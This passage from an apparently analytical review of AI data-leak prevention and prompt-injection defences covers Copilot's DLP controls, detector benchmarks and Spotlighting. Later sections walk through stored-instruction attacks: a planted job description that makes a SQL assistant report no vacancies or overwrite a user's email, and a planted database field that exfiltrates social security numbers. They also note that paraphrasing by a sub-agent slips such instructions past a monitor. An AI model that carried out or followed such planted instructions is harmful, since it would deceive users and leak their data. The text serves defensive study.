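Even that small advantage is doubtful. When Desai and colleagues removed entity recognition or the knowledge graph, the result on PIIBench stayed the same, but removing the check on answers raised the misses to 20, the same number as for patterns alone. So the two extra catches came from a check that runs after the model has received the data. That check might stop a user from seeing the data again, but as Desai and colleagues point out, output checks can't undo an upstream leak.

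The set closest to office work, EnterpriseScenarios, covers healthcare, finance and proprietary information. The published percentages imply 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones, which gives these counts:

| System | Unsafe prompts caught, of 22 | Safe prompts flagged, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 15 | 22 |
| Patterns only | 15 | 14 |
| Patterns and entity recognition | 15 | 14 |
| Entity recognition only | 6 | 0 |
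| Keyword blocking | 22 | 14 |

SafeGPT caught fewer leaks here than a list of keywords did, and it interrupted more harmless requests. Its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) was 79%. Desai and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge graph, which flagged company terms in innocent contexts, and call the result a deliberate preference for protecting intellectual property. That explanation is harder to accept because the extra alerts caught no leaks that patterns missed. The keyword list's perfect detection rate may also be due to the artificial prompts, whose writers perhaps used obvious words more often than employees would.

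On the third set, which covers toxic content and policy violations, SafeGPT made no mistakes and the other systems caught nothing. The comparison isn't fair, because the other systems were checking for card numbers and names.

The paper's headline figures, 92% precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and an 87% detection rate, do not appear in its tables. Pooling all three sets gives roughly 82% precision and 80% detection, and even those figures depend on the perfect score for toxic content. The three-stage design is reasonable, but these tests are poor evidence that the later stages stop leaks better than patterns do. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may miss the ambiguity of real work, and they did not test delays at scale or deliberate evasion.

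### How Purview controls Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses an employee's emails, documents and chats to answer questions, and Copilot Chat is its chat window. Data loss prevention (DLP) in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, mainly restricts what information both may use.

The older of its two main rules depends on sensitivity labels. An administrator chooses a label, such as "Confidential", and Copilot must then leave the contents of any file or email with that label out of its answers. Microsoft (2025) made this rule generally available from late June 2025. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes testing the rule by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

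Microsoft says an excluded item can still appear among the answer's citations. Its title alone can reveal sensitive information. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee plan her goals and draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". A working label rule would keep the file's contents out of the answer, but she might still learn about the restructuring from the title in a citation.

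The newer rule checks what the user types. Microsoft released it in preview in November 2025 and planned general release from late March 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). The administrator chooses from Microsoft's "sensitive information types", such as passport or card numbers, or defines new ones. If a prompt contains one, Copilot doesn't answer or use the data in any search. A milder version blocks only the web search, so Copilot can still answer from internal sources. Hoitingh notes that each policy can use only one of these two actions. Microsoft also has a control that keeps outside email away from Copilot, and since July 2026 users have seen the same message whenever any of these policies restricts content (Microsoft, 2026).

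These rules examine only labels and typed text, so an employee who types one customer's card number gets a refusal, but the prompt check doesn't look inside a spreadsheet she uploads, even if it contains thousands of card numbers. At the start of December 2026, Hoitingh warned that files uploaded to or linked in Copilot prompts were still not scanned, though a preview of scanning was coming. The label rule also excludes calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025, according to Microsoft's documentation, and a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

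The label rule also can't protect a document that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

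Both rules apply on top of the employee's own file permissions. Copilot works within those permissions, so it shouldn't reveal a file that she couldn't open herself. But many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Finding a sensitive file among thousands used to take patience, which helped protect many of them. John quotes Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for agents, as saying that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people. Copilot removes most of that friction, even though the permissions stay the same.

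### The Copilot failure of early 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though they had set DLP policies to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. In an advisory of 3 February, it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix across its servers, according to Office 365 IT Pros.

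Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the fault affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. A notice about it appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the health service told the BBC that any drafts and sent emails stayed with their authors and that the fault had exposed no patient data.

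Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". According to the full statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but Copilot had not behaved as intended, because it is designed to exclude protected content.

The claim about access is plausible because, by Microsoft's account, the user had written the emails herself and they were in her own folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could also read whole threads, including incoming messages, but she would have received those anyway. The broad permissions that worry John matter less here than they would for a shared site. None of these accounts shows one employee reading another's mail, so they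 provide no evidence of a downstream leak.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* rightly objects that the customers' rule was about whether the AI could process the emails, whatever the user's clearance. An organisation might forbid AI processing because of a client contract or a regulator, and it would have broken that commitment even if the only reader was the email's author. It is also hard to say that the policies "remained intact" in any useful sense, because Copilot did not apply the settings to two folders, even though they were still in place.

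An employee could also copy a summary of a confidential email into a new message, which may not carry the email's label, and forward the message to people who should never see the original. None of the accounts reports that this happened, but the rule would have prevented it by keeping the email out of the summary.

Perhaps the most worrying part of the failure is that a review of the settings would have found nothing wrong, because the emails had the right labels and the administrators had configured the right policy. Office 365 IT Pros remark that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious one to test. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) recommends that customers test enforcement themselves. A company could put a labelled email with an invented code name in every folder, ask Copilot about the name each week,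 and raise an alarm if the answer contains anything from the email.

### Netskope's alert counts

Netskope runs a network security service, so it can count how often its customers' AI rules fire. Its report, which Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) announced on 27 July, covers a subset of its customers from June 2025 to July 2026. The original presents the breakdown in a chart. Express Computer gives the figures in words:

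| Type of alert | Per 10,000 AI alerts |
|---|---|
| Upstream leak | 8,752 |
| Downstream leak | 924 |
| Content filtering | 154 |
| Prompt injection or jailbreak attempt | 129 |
| Deliberate request for sensitive data | 28 |
| Malicious code in an answer | 5 |

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. The listed figures don't account for 8 alerts, which presumably fall under the report's remaining category, piracy and copyright.

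These are a vendor's alert counts, not confirmed incidents or measures of harm. An alert means traffic matched a rule, so a customer with stricter rules produces more alerts from the same behaviour. Netskope counts attempts to send data in breach of policy, which would include attempts that its product stopped. Its categories are also broad. If a company approves a chatbot for general questions only, an answer containing program code is a downstream violation, even if the answer reveals nothing secret.

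In the table, these customers' tools flag pasted data about 68 times as often as attacks, but that ratio doesn't measure relative danger. Netskope rates prompt injection as critical and downstream violations as low to moderate, and describes the harm from upstream leaks as cumulative. According to Express Computer, regulated data and source code each make up 35% of upstream violations, other intellectual property 20%, and passwords and keys 10%. Although passwords and keys are the smallest category, one working password could do more harm than many pasted paragraphs.

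The report emphasises growth in downstream violations, which rose from 12 to 31 a week at a typical organisation, while upstream violations rose from 44 to 69. In the table, upstream alerts outnumber downstream ones by more than nine to one, a much higher ratio than in the weekly figures. Netskope's charts label the weekly figures as medians, so a few organisations with huge numbers of upstream alerts could account for the difference.

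Use of AI grew faster than either kind of violation. The typical organisation went from 1,498 prompts a week to 4,731. A crude calculation, dividing median violations by median prompts, suggests that downstream violations fell from about 8 per 1,000 prompts to between 6 and 7, and upstream violations from about 29 to 15. Netskope attributes the increase in the number of downstream violations to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. MCP traffic among its customers roughly quadrupled in ten weeks, and more connections to internal data would plausibly produce more such alerts. But the violations rose over a whole year, and Netskope doesn't separate the organisations that adopted MCP from those that didn't.

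## Detecting planted instructions in prompts and documents

Whether an instruction is an attack can depend on who wrote it, whereas a card number is sensitive whoever types it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. The request is ordinary if the account's owner types it, but it is an attack if it appears in a document that she has asked an assistant to summarise.

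An injection detector therefore has to determine who has authority to instruct the model. In the retailer's assistant, the developer sets the rules, and the customer can ask for anything within them. The author of a help page or delivery note supplies information but can't give orders. Many detectors receive only the text, without its author's name or the user's request, so they have to infer who has authority from the wording.

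### Three cases that wording can't settle

A supplier emails the retailer's buyer and asks her to confirm by Friday how many grinders she wants. If the buyer has asked her assistant to summarise her inbox, it should only report the request. If she has asked it to answer routine supplier emails, it should reply, because she has authorised it to. If it replies without being asked to, Hines and colleagues call that an "accidental" injection, because the supplier meant no harm. The email is the same in each case, so a detector can't tell the cases apart without knowing what the buyer asked for. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists harmless requests from third parties among the things that detectors wrongly flag.

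In the second case, a security trainer writes a manual that quotes a real attack, and an employee asks a model to summarize it. The trainer doesn't want anyone to obey the quotation, so the manual isn't an attack. But the model could mistake the quotation for a command, so there is some reason to block the manual. A company that trains its staff in security would probably prefer to let the manual through and record it.

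In the third case, a customer asks for her delivery date by email, then tells the assistant to forget the email and show the date on screen. Many attacks also try to cancel an earlier instruction, but she can cancel this one because she gave it. She couldn't cancel the rule about other people's orders, which the developer set. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that a shop's chatbot uses to screen messages for any attempt to "manipulate, override, or redirect" the assistant's instructions. A later line refers more narrowly to instructions from the system, developer or assistant, but a model that applied the quoted wording broadly could easily flag the customer's change of mind.

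Many detectors look for text that reads like an instruction in a place where only data belongs. *PIShield* (2025) describes one such detector and acknowledges that the detector may flag harmless instructions that legitimately appear in the data, and that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often unclear.

### Phrase rules

The simplest detector searches for phrases and patterns common in known attacks, much as a DLP tool searches for keywords. It is fast, takes little compute, and logs exactly which phrase caused the alert. But it would flag the security manual, because an attack quoted there matches the same patterns as a real one.

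Phrase rules also miss any attack whose wording nobody has listed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a tool called prompt-shield on three outside collections not used in its design: 200 attack templates, 5,968 attacks from NVIDIA's Garak vulnerability scanner, and 2,108 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Pattern matching's detection rate for subtle indirect injections levelled off at about 35% to 45%.

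### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers work here as they do in DLP tools, but they learn from attacks and ordinary prompts. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, set out each step for a detector that happens to share its name with Keleş's classifier:

1. They collected about 20,000 English texts, roughly half of them harmless. They made many of the others by adding known types of attack to harmless texts, and took the rest from a public hacking competition.
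2. They trained an existing language model further on these texts, so that it gave each text a score for how likely it was to contain an injection.
3. They ran the detector on about 24,000 texts from other sources and counted how many attacks and how many harmless texts scored above each possible threshold.
4. They chose thresholds that gave particular false-positive rates, starting at 1%.

The last step matters because many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. When Jacob and colleagues ran Meta's Prompt Guard at 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. To get the false-positive rate down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where it caught only 12.8% of the attacks. In Meta's own tests, it caught 71% at the same false-positive rate, so the choice of test texts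 made more difference than the threshold.

Their own detector did much better on the same texts:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per 10,000 harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 5 |

If the retailer's customers send 10,000 messages a day, the first row means a hundred interrupted conversations a day. Most of those alerts could be false because attacks are rare. The last row means only five interrupted conversations, but the detector would miss more than half of the attacks.

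These figures come from a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is large for a model that has to read every message. A model with 184 million parameters, trained the same way, reached 43.2% detection at 1%. Jacob and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the test texts, which they say they should have avoided, and they left out tool calls and longer conversations.

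They concentrate on indirect injection, reasoning that someone chatting directly with a model is unlikely to attack herself. By that reasoning, a model provider who screens every conversation will read mostly harmless text. This is only partly reassuring for the retailer, since a customer could have a reason to attack the shop.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

If the word "ignore" appears in many attacks, a classifier may learn to flag the word instead of the attack. A programmer who asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code then gets no answer. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this error called NotInject. They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a model write 339 harmless texts that each contained one, two or three of them.

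Li and Liu's percentages imply that Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339. A popular detector from ProtectAI flagged 147, too many for it to be useful to anyone who writes about software. Li and Liu's own detector, now called PIGuard, flagged 43.

They trained PIGuard on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then took an extra step to remove the bias. They fed the trained classifier every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so the classifier must have wrongly learned to associate any word it flagged with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from about 36% to 13%, while its detection rate rose from 76% to 77%. It still flagged about one in seven of the other harmless texts in their tests.

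This remedy may work mainly on texts like those it adds to the training data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors with and without tricky harmless examples. The extra examples nearly eliminated false alarms on specially written test prompts, but most false alarms on security-related prompts from public sources remained. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, yet it flagged about a third of those public prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of their three trained detectors, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

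Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so a third is far too high an estimate for everyday traffic, though it may be fair for a security team, whose ordinary questions are about attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports an even worse result for the tool LLM Guard. On a test where harmless prompts contained attack-like wording, it caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

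Some newer models produce fewer false positives on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Both models screen for unsafe content in general. A model can have a low false-positive rate simply because it rarely flags anything. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged one of the 339 harmless texts but caught only 28% of attacks.

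### A second model as judge

A general-purpose model can also act as a detector without special training. The application gives it the suspicious text, ideally with the user's request, and asks whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The answer can be a plain yes or no, or a score if the application can read the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no".

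A judge that is given the request could in principle handle the supplier's email correctly, but it is slower. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o took about eight seconds per text as a judge, while PIGuard took 15 milliseconds and was only slightly less accurate.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models detect injections in web pages. It used pairs of pages that differed only in whether an injection was present, and most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score but flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of them but missed more attacks. The published figures for HTML pages imply that Astra caught about 97% of the injections and Opus about 80%. A company choosing between them would have to weigh Astra's extra detections against its extra false alarms.

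Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, with 0.8 billion parameters, to score the attacked page in each pair higher than its clean copy. It had a higher F1 than any of the judges. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.4% of the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. The training and test pages came from the same collection, which gives the detector an advantage over judges that had no such training. The collection probably leaves out some difficult attacks, because Chen and colleagues kept an injection only if it won at least four of six votes from three AI models.

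Those votes also provide unusual data on live traffic. A classifier and 25 phrase patterns had picked out about 1.09 million different pages that a browser agent had read, and the three models judged that only 5.3% contained a working injection. Chen and colleagues may have used broad criteria to gather material, so 5.3% isn't a fair precision figure for a detector set to block pages.

In the same tests, some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed it anyway while doing a task, which is a good reason to make the judge a separate step. But the judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so it may be misled in the same way as the assistant it protects.

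Near-perfect scores for judges warrant some caution. Xie and colleagues' screening prompt caught at least 99.6% of the attacks on their shop chatbot, but they had repeatedly refined it against known types of attack before testing it. The test used only 250 attacks and 250 customer questions, so a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 0.4 percentage points.

### Known-answer tests and internal signals

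A known-answer test runs suspicious text through a model used only for the test. In *DataSentinel* (2025), the defender generates a secret key of about seven random characters, then instructs a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If the key appears in the output, the system treats the text as clean. Otherwise, something in the text has probably diverted the model from its instruction, and the system flags the text.

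This method tests what the text does to a model, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases. It doesn't settle the question of authority, though, because the quotation in the security manual could distract the detection model just as a real attack would. The result is also only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust if there are too many false alarms.

Other detectors use signals from inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for prompts with and without injections and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *PIShield* reports that models trained to follow instructions represent the two kinds of prompt differently. Another method, AlignSentinel, uses a model's attention (how strongly it relates one part of the text to another) to separate instructions that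 fit the user's task from those that don't, which is closer to what a detector must decide about the supplier's email.

The retailer couldn't use either method on a model it rents unless the provider gave it access to those internal numbers. Tests also tend to overstate how well probes work. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a study by Fomin in which the usual way of dividing data into training and test sets raised a common accuracy score by up to 8.4 points, compared with testing on an entire dataset the detector had never seen.

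### How well the scores carry over

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a detector's results on one benchmark predict its results on another. Liu ran fifteen detectors and two judges on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work in settings such as banking and retail, and the detectors read what the agents' tools returned. For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives and counted the attacks it caught. The last column instead uses the default threshold and counts the AgentDojo tasks in which at least one harmless tool result would have set off an alert.

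| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | not given |
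| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | not given |

PIGuard ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark but near the bottom on AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 texts from BIPIA. These didn't include the attacks he used for testing, but they came from the same benchmark, so PIGuard was in effect tested on material very similar to its training data.

PIGuard's training data had also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the planted texts whose attacks were in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attacks were not, so training on an attack did not help it detect that attack inside unfamiliar text. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks that Liu searched for, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Horizon-Labs scored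 highest on both agent benchmarks.

False alarms were more predictable than detections, since detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. But false alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict rates on the agent benchmarks. The ProtectAI detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

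False alarms also accumulate over a task. The coffee-machine request produces three tool results. If a detector had an independent 30% chance of flagging each harmless result, it would interrupt about two in three such requests (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66).

The judges did moderately well on the agent benchmarks, but the question Liu gave them was mostly about actions. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's question and more than 60% of the attacks involving code. With a broader question, the judges might have caught more of the attacks that changed answers, but they might also have raised more false alarms.

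These exact percentages won't hold elsewhere, because both agent benchmarks are simulations, Liu couldn't include commercial services, and he chose each threshold on the same harmless texts he then used for scoring. His practical advice is still sound. A team should collect its own agent's harmless tool results, run a candidate detector on them and count the tasks the detector would have stopped.

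### Marking text as data

Marking changes how the application presents outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. Unlike detection, it does not check whether an attack is present, so marking alone produces no alert and blocks no text. The employee can still get her summary of the security manual, and the buyer's assistant can still read the supplier's email.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call their version Spotlighting and describe three forms. *Delimiting* puts special symbols before and after the outside text. *Datamarking* replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the marking runs throughout. *Encoding* converts the text into a standard code such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells the model not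 to obey anything in the marked text.

The researchers tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a simple attack that told the model to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut the attacks' success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking didn't reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in decoding the text. GPT-4 mostly decoded it correctly. These were 2023 models facing one easy kind of attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would protect a current agent.

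Google later tried a variant on emails for its Gemini models, inserting a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this made the model less likely to follow injections and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. Hines and colleagues had meant the marking to show the model where text came from, but the Gemini tests suggested that it worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection. If that is right, the marking's success depends more on an injection's wording than its designers intended.

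Microsoft has since put Spotlighting into public preview as part of Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injections. According to the announcement, Spotlighting still transforms outside text before the model reads it, as in the original research, but now also detects suspicious instructions and blocks unsafe content. The sample reply contains a verdict, the offending sentence, a risk level and a reason. Microsoft also repeats the 2024 result that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from over 50% to below 2%. The 2024 experiments tested marking alone, so this result isn't evidence that the detector is accurate.

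### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that organisations shouldn't expect any of these methods to stop prompt injection. His first premise is that language models can't strictly separate instructions from data. Developers fixed SQL injection by having the database keep commands separate from values, so that it never runs a value as a command. A language model, however, only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training and marking can make it favour the developer's instructions, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions planted elsewhere in the text.

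The second premise is that an attacker can word an instruction in unlimited ways, so no list of forbidden phrases can be complete. David C concludes that an organisation can make prompt injection less likely or less harmful but may never eliminate it. He advises buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" it, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

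The first premise is hard to dispute for current models, but it doesn't by itself rule out a good detector, which could be a separate program with a single job. The conclusion about detectors depends on the second premise, which David C applies specifically to phrase lists. A trained classifier can recognise wordings that nobody has listed, but Liu's test results suggest that it often misses too many when the surrounding text changes. Liu treats his detection rates as upper limits because detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks in these tests.

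A security boundary has to hold for every input, including those an attacker chooses. A detector that catches 95% of attempts does not meet this standard. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Lowering the risk is still worthwhile, and those twenty attempts would also produce about nineteen alerts. A security team that responded to the first few could block the sender before an attempt succeeded. The alerts help less if a single email contains the whole attack, or if nobody reads them.

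In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined phrase rules and a trained classifier with limits on the authority of retrieved text and a check on the chatbot's answers. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a typical delay of 61 milliseconds. At that false-positive rate, the retailer's 10,000 harmless messages a day would produce 480 false alarms.

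David C doesn't really disagree with the reply. He recommends both marking and monitoring, but objects to relying on them where a failure would be serious. A chatbot that only answers questions from public help pages can do little harm if an injection succeeds, and may not justify 480 false alarms a day. An assistant that can issue refunds could do more harm. A detector is worth having there, but the retailer also needs a limit in ordinary code that applies whatever the model has read, such as refusing any refund larger than the order.

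## Instructions hidden in database results and API responses

Someone other than the user can store an instruction in a database row months before the model's query returns it. A detector that checks only the user's question and the model's query will miss the instruction, because the question is harmless and the query is valid.

### A planted job description

*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a job board where recruiters post vacancies. The site's assistant turns each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and writes its answer from the results.

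1. An attacker posts a vacancy whose description contains an instruction to tell users that there are no jobs.
2. The website stores the vacancy in its database like any other.
3. A job seeker asks the assistant for the five most recent postings.
4. The application sends the model her question, along with a description of the database's tables.
5. The model writes a query for the titles and descriptions of recent postings.
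6. The application runs the query, and the database returns the planted description among the results.
7. The application adds the results to the prompt, and the model follows the instruction.
8. The job seeker reads that no jobs are available.

Her question at step 3 is an ordinary request, and the query at step 5 only reads public postings, so a detector that checks either one finds nothing suspicious. The answer at step 8 is a short sentence that would be correct if there were no vacancies, and it contains no sensitive data for a DLP tool to flag. Only a monitor that reads the results between steps 6 and 7 can catch the instruction before it reaches the model.

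The website could also scan each description when a recruiter submits it. But the submission form doesn't use AI, so a team that monitors prompts may not think to cover it. That scan would also miss descriptions imported from another system or stored before the scan was added. Scanning search results covers all of these descriptions, but the same description is scanned again every time a search returns it.

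The magazine article draws on the group's conference paper, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, which tested the attack on a purpose-built job board running GPT-3.5. The attack worked in all 20 attempts when the assistant could run only one query per question, and in 60% of attempts when it could run several before answering. In the remaining 40%, the assistant left out the planted posting or listed it with the rest.

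A more harmful instruction worked every time in the version with several queries. It made the assistant replace another user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset that user's password. The assistant then answered the original question as usual, so the person who asked saw nothing wrong.

### Five applications, two models

Pedro and colleagues then tested five open-source applications that let people query a database in plain language. They ran four with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the fifth, Dataherald, only with GPT-4 because it didn't work well with the older model. Two security analysts each spent up to three hours attacking each application. A small model trained to write attacks also made up to 40 attempts on each. The table shows the number of combinations of application and model in which each attack succeeded, excluding those where the design made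 the attack impossible.

| Attack | Where the instruction enters | Analysts | Automated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the database | User's question | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Give a false answer | Stored row | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Run further queries, including a change | Stored row | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The analysts' one failure involved an application that sometimes crashed with GPT-3.5, so it may say little about that application's defences.

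Two design limits blocked whole types of attack. Dataherald's code rejects any query that would change data, which ruled out the first and third attacks. Another application, Na2SQL, runs only one query per question, so an instruction in the results can't trigger a second. But Na2SQL doesn't block changes to data, so the analysts could still make one by typing the request themselves. Neither limit prevented the false answer, because that attack needs only the query the user wanted.

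Both limits are enforced in code. When Pedro and colleagues instead told the model in its instructions not to change the database, they found a way around the ban. Some of the frameworks also cut off long query results, which made attacks with several steps harder but didn't rule them out.

The five applications were chosen largely for their popularity on GitHub, and two came from the same code repository, so they can't show how common the weakness is in commercial products. The analysts' success rate also measures what a determined person can achieve in an afternoon, which is harder for a defence to withstand than a fixed list of attacks.

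### Tests on newer models

The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that study date from 2023. Newer models resist stored instructions better, but the improvement is uneven.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested five models from 2025 in an assistant that could query an employee database and send emails. Social security numbers were in a private table that only privileged staff could query. The attacker could write only to a public table, and put the instruction in its department name column. The instruction took effect when a privileged colleague asked something ordinary, such as which department Mark worked in. The private table's access controls didn't help, because the assistant ran queries with the colleague's rights. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the numbers reached the attacker's email address.

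When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers from the largest database about once in 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 and GPT-4.1 once in 56. Across all conditions, o4-mini leaked them once in 3,000 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But Sonnet 4 sometimes obeyed in a version without email, where the instruction was to copy the numbers into the public table. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses in particular.

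The researchers also tested a mixed system, in which GPT-4.1 mini queried the database and Sonnet 4 coordinated the work. It leaked the numbers once in every 6 to 16 questions. The smaller model had paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, so the suspicious wording never reached Sonnet 4. A monitor that reads only the messages between the two models would miss that wording too, which is a good reason to scan the raw rows.

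In tests of attacks on data-analysis agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted SQL commands in table cells and column comments. They ran 25 such attacks on each of four newer models within the same open-source agent:

| Model | Attacks that had an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% |

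These rates look high partly because Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer. With only 25 attacks, each success adds four percentage points, so the gap between the first two models isn't meaningful. The surrounding product seems to matter at least as much as the model. None of the 25 attacks worked on Databricks Genie Code, a commercial analytics agent, while 24% worked on BigQuery's agent. When Genie Code resisted hijacking attempts, it often cited a policy it had to follow.

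*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that instructions planted in source documents succeeded an average of 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, a more recent model, compared with 55.8% against GPT-4o. Four types of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 between 0% and 5% of the time, so something else must have raised the average, most likely falsification, which succeeded in every trial against GPT-4o. If so, the false job-board answer is close to the kind of attack that still works best against a current model.

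A low success rate is less reassuring for stored instructions than for typed ones. An attacker who types an instruction gets one attempt per message, but a planted row gives the attacker another attempt whenever someone's question retrieves it. Naik and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1 in 500 success rate could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people, which implies one relevant question per person per day.

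### Four defences around the query

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into a set of extensions called LangShield. Three restrict what the model can do with the database, and only the fourth looks for planted text.

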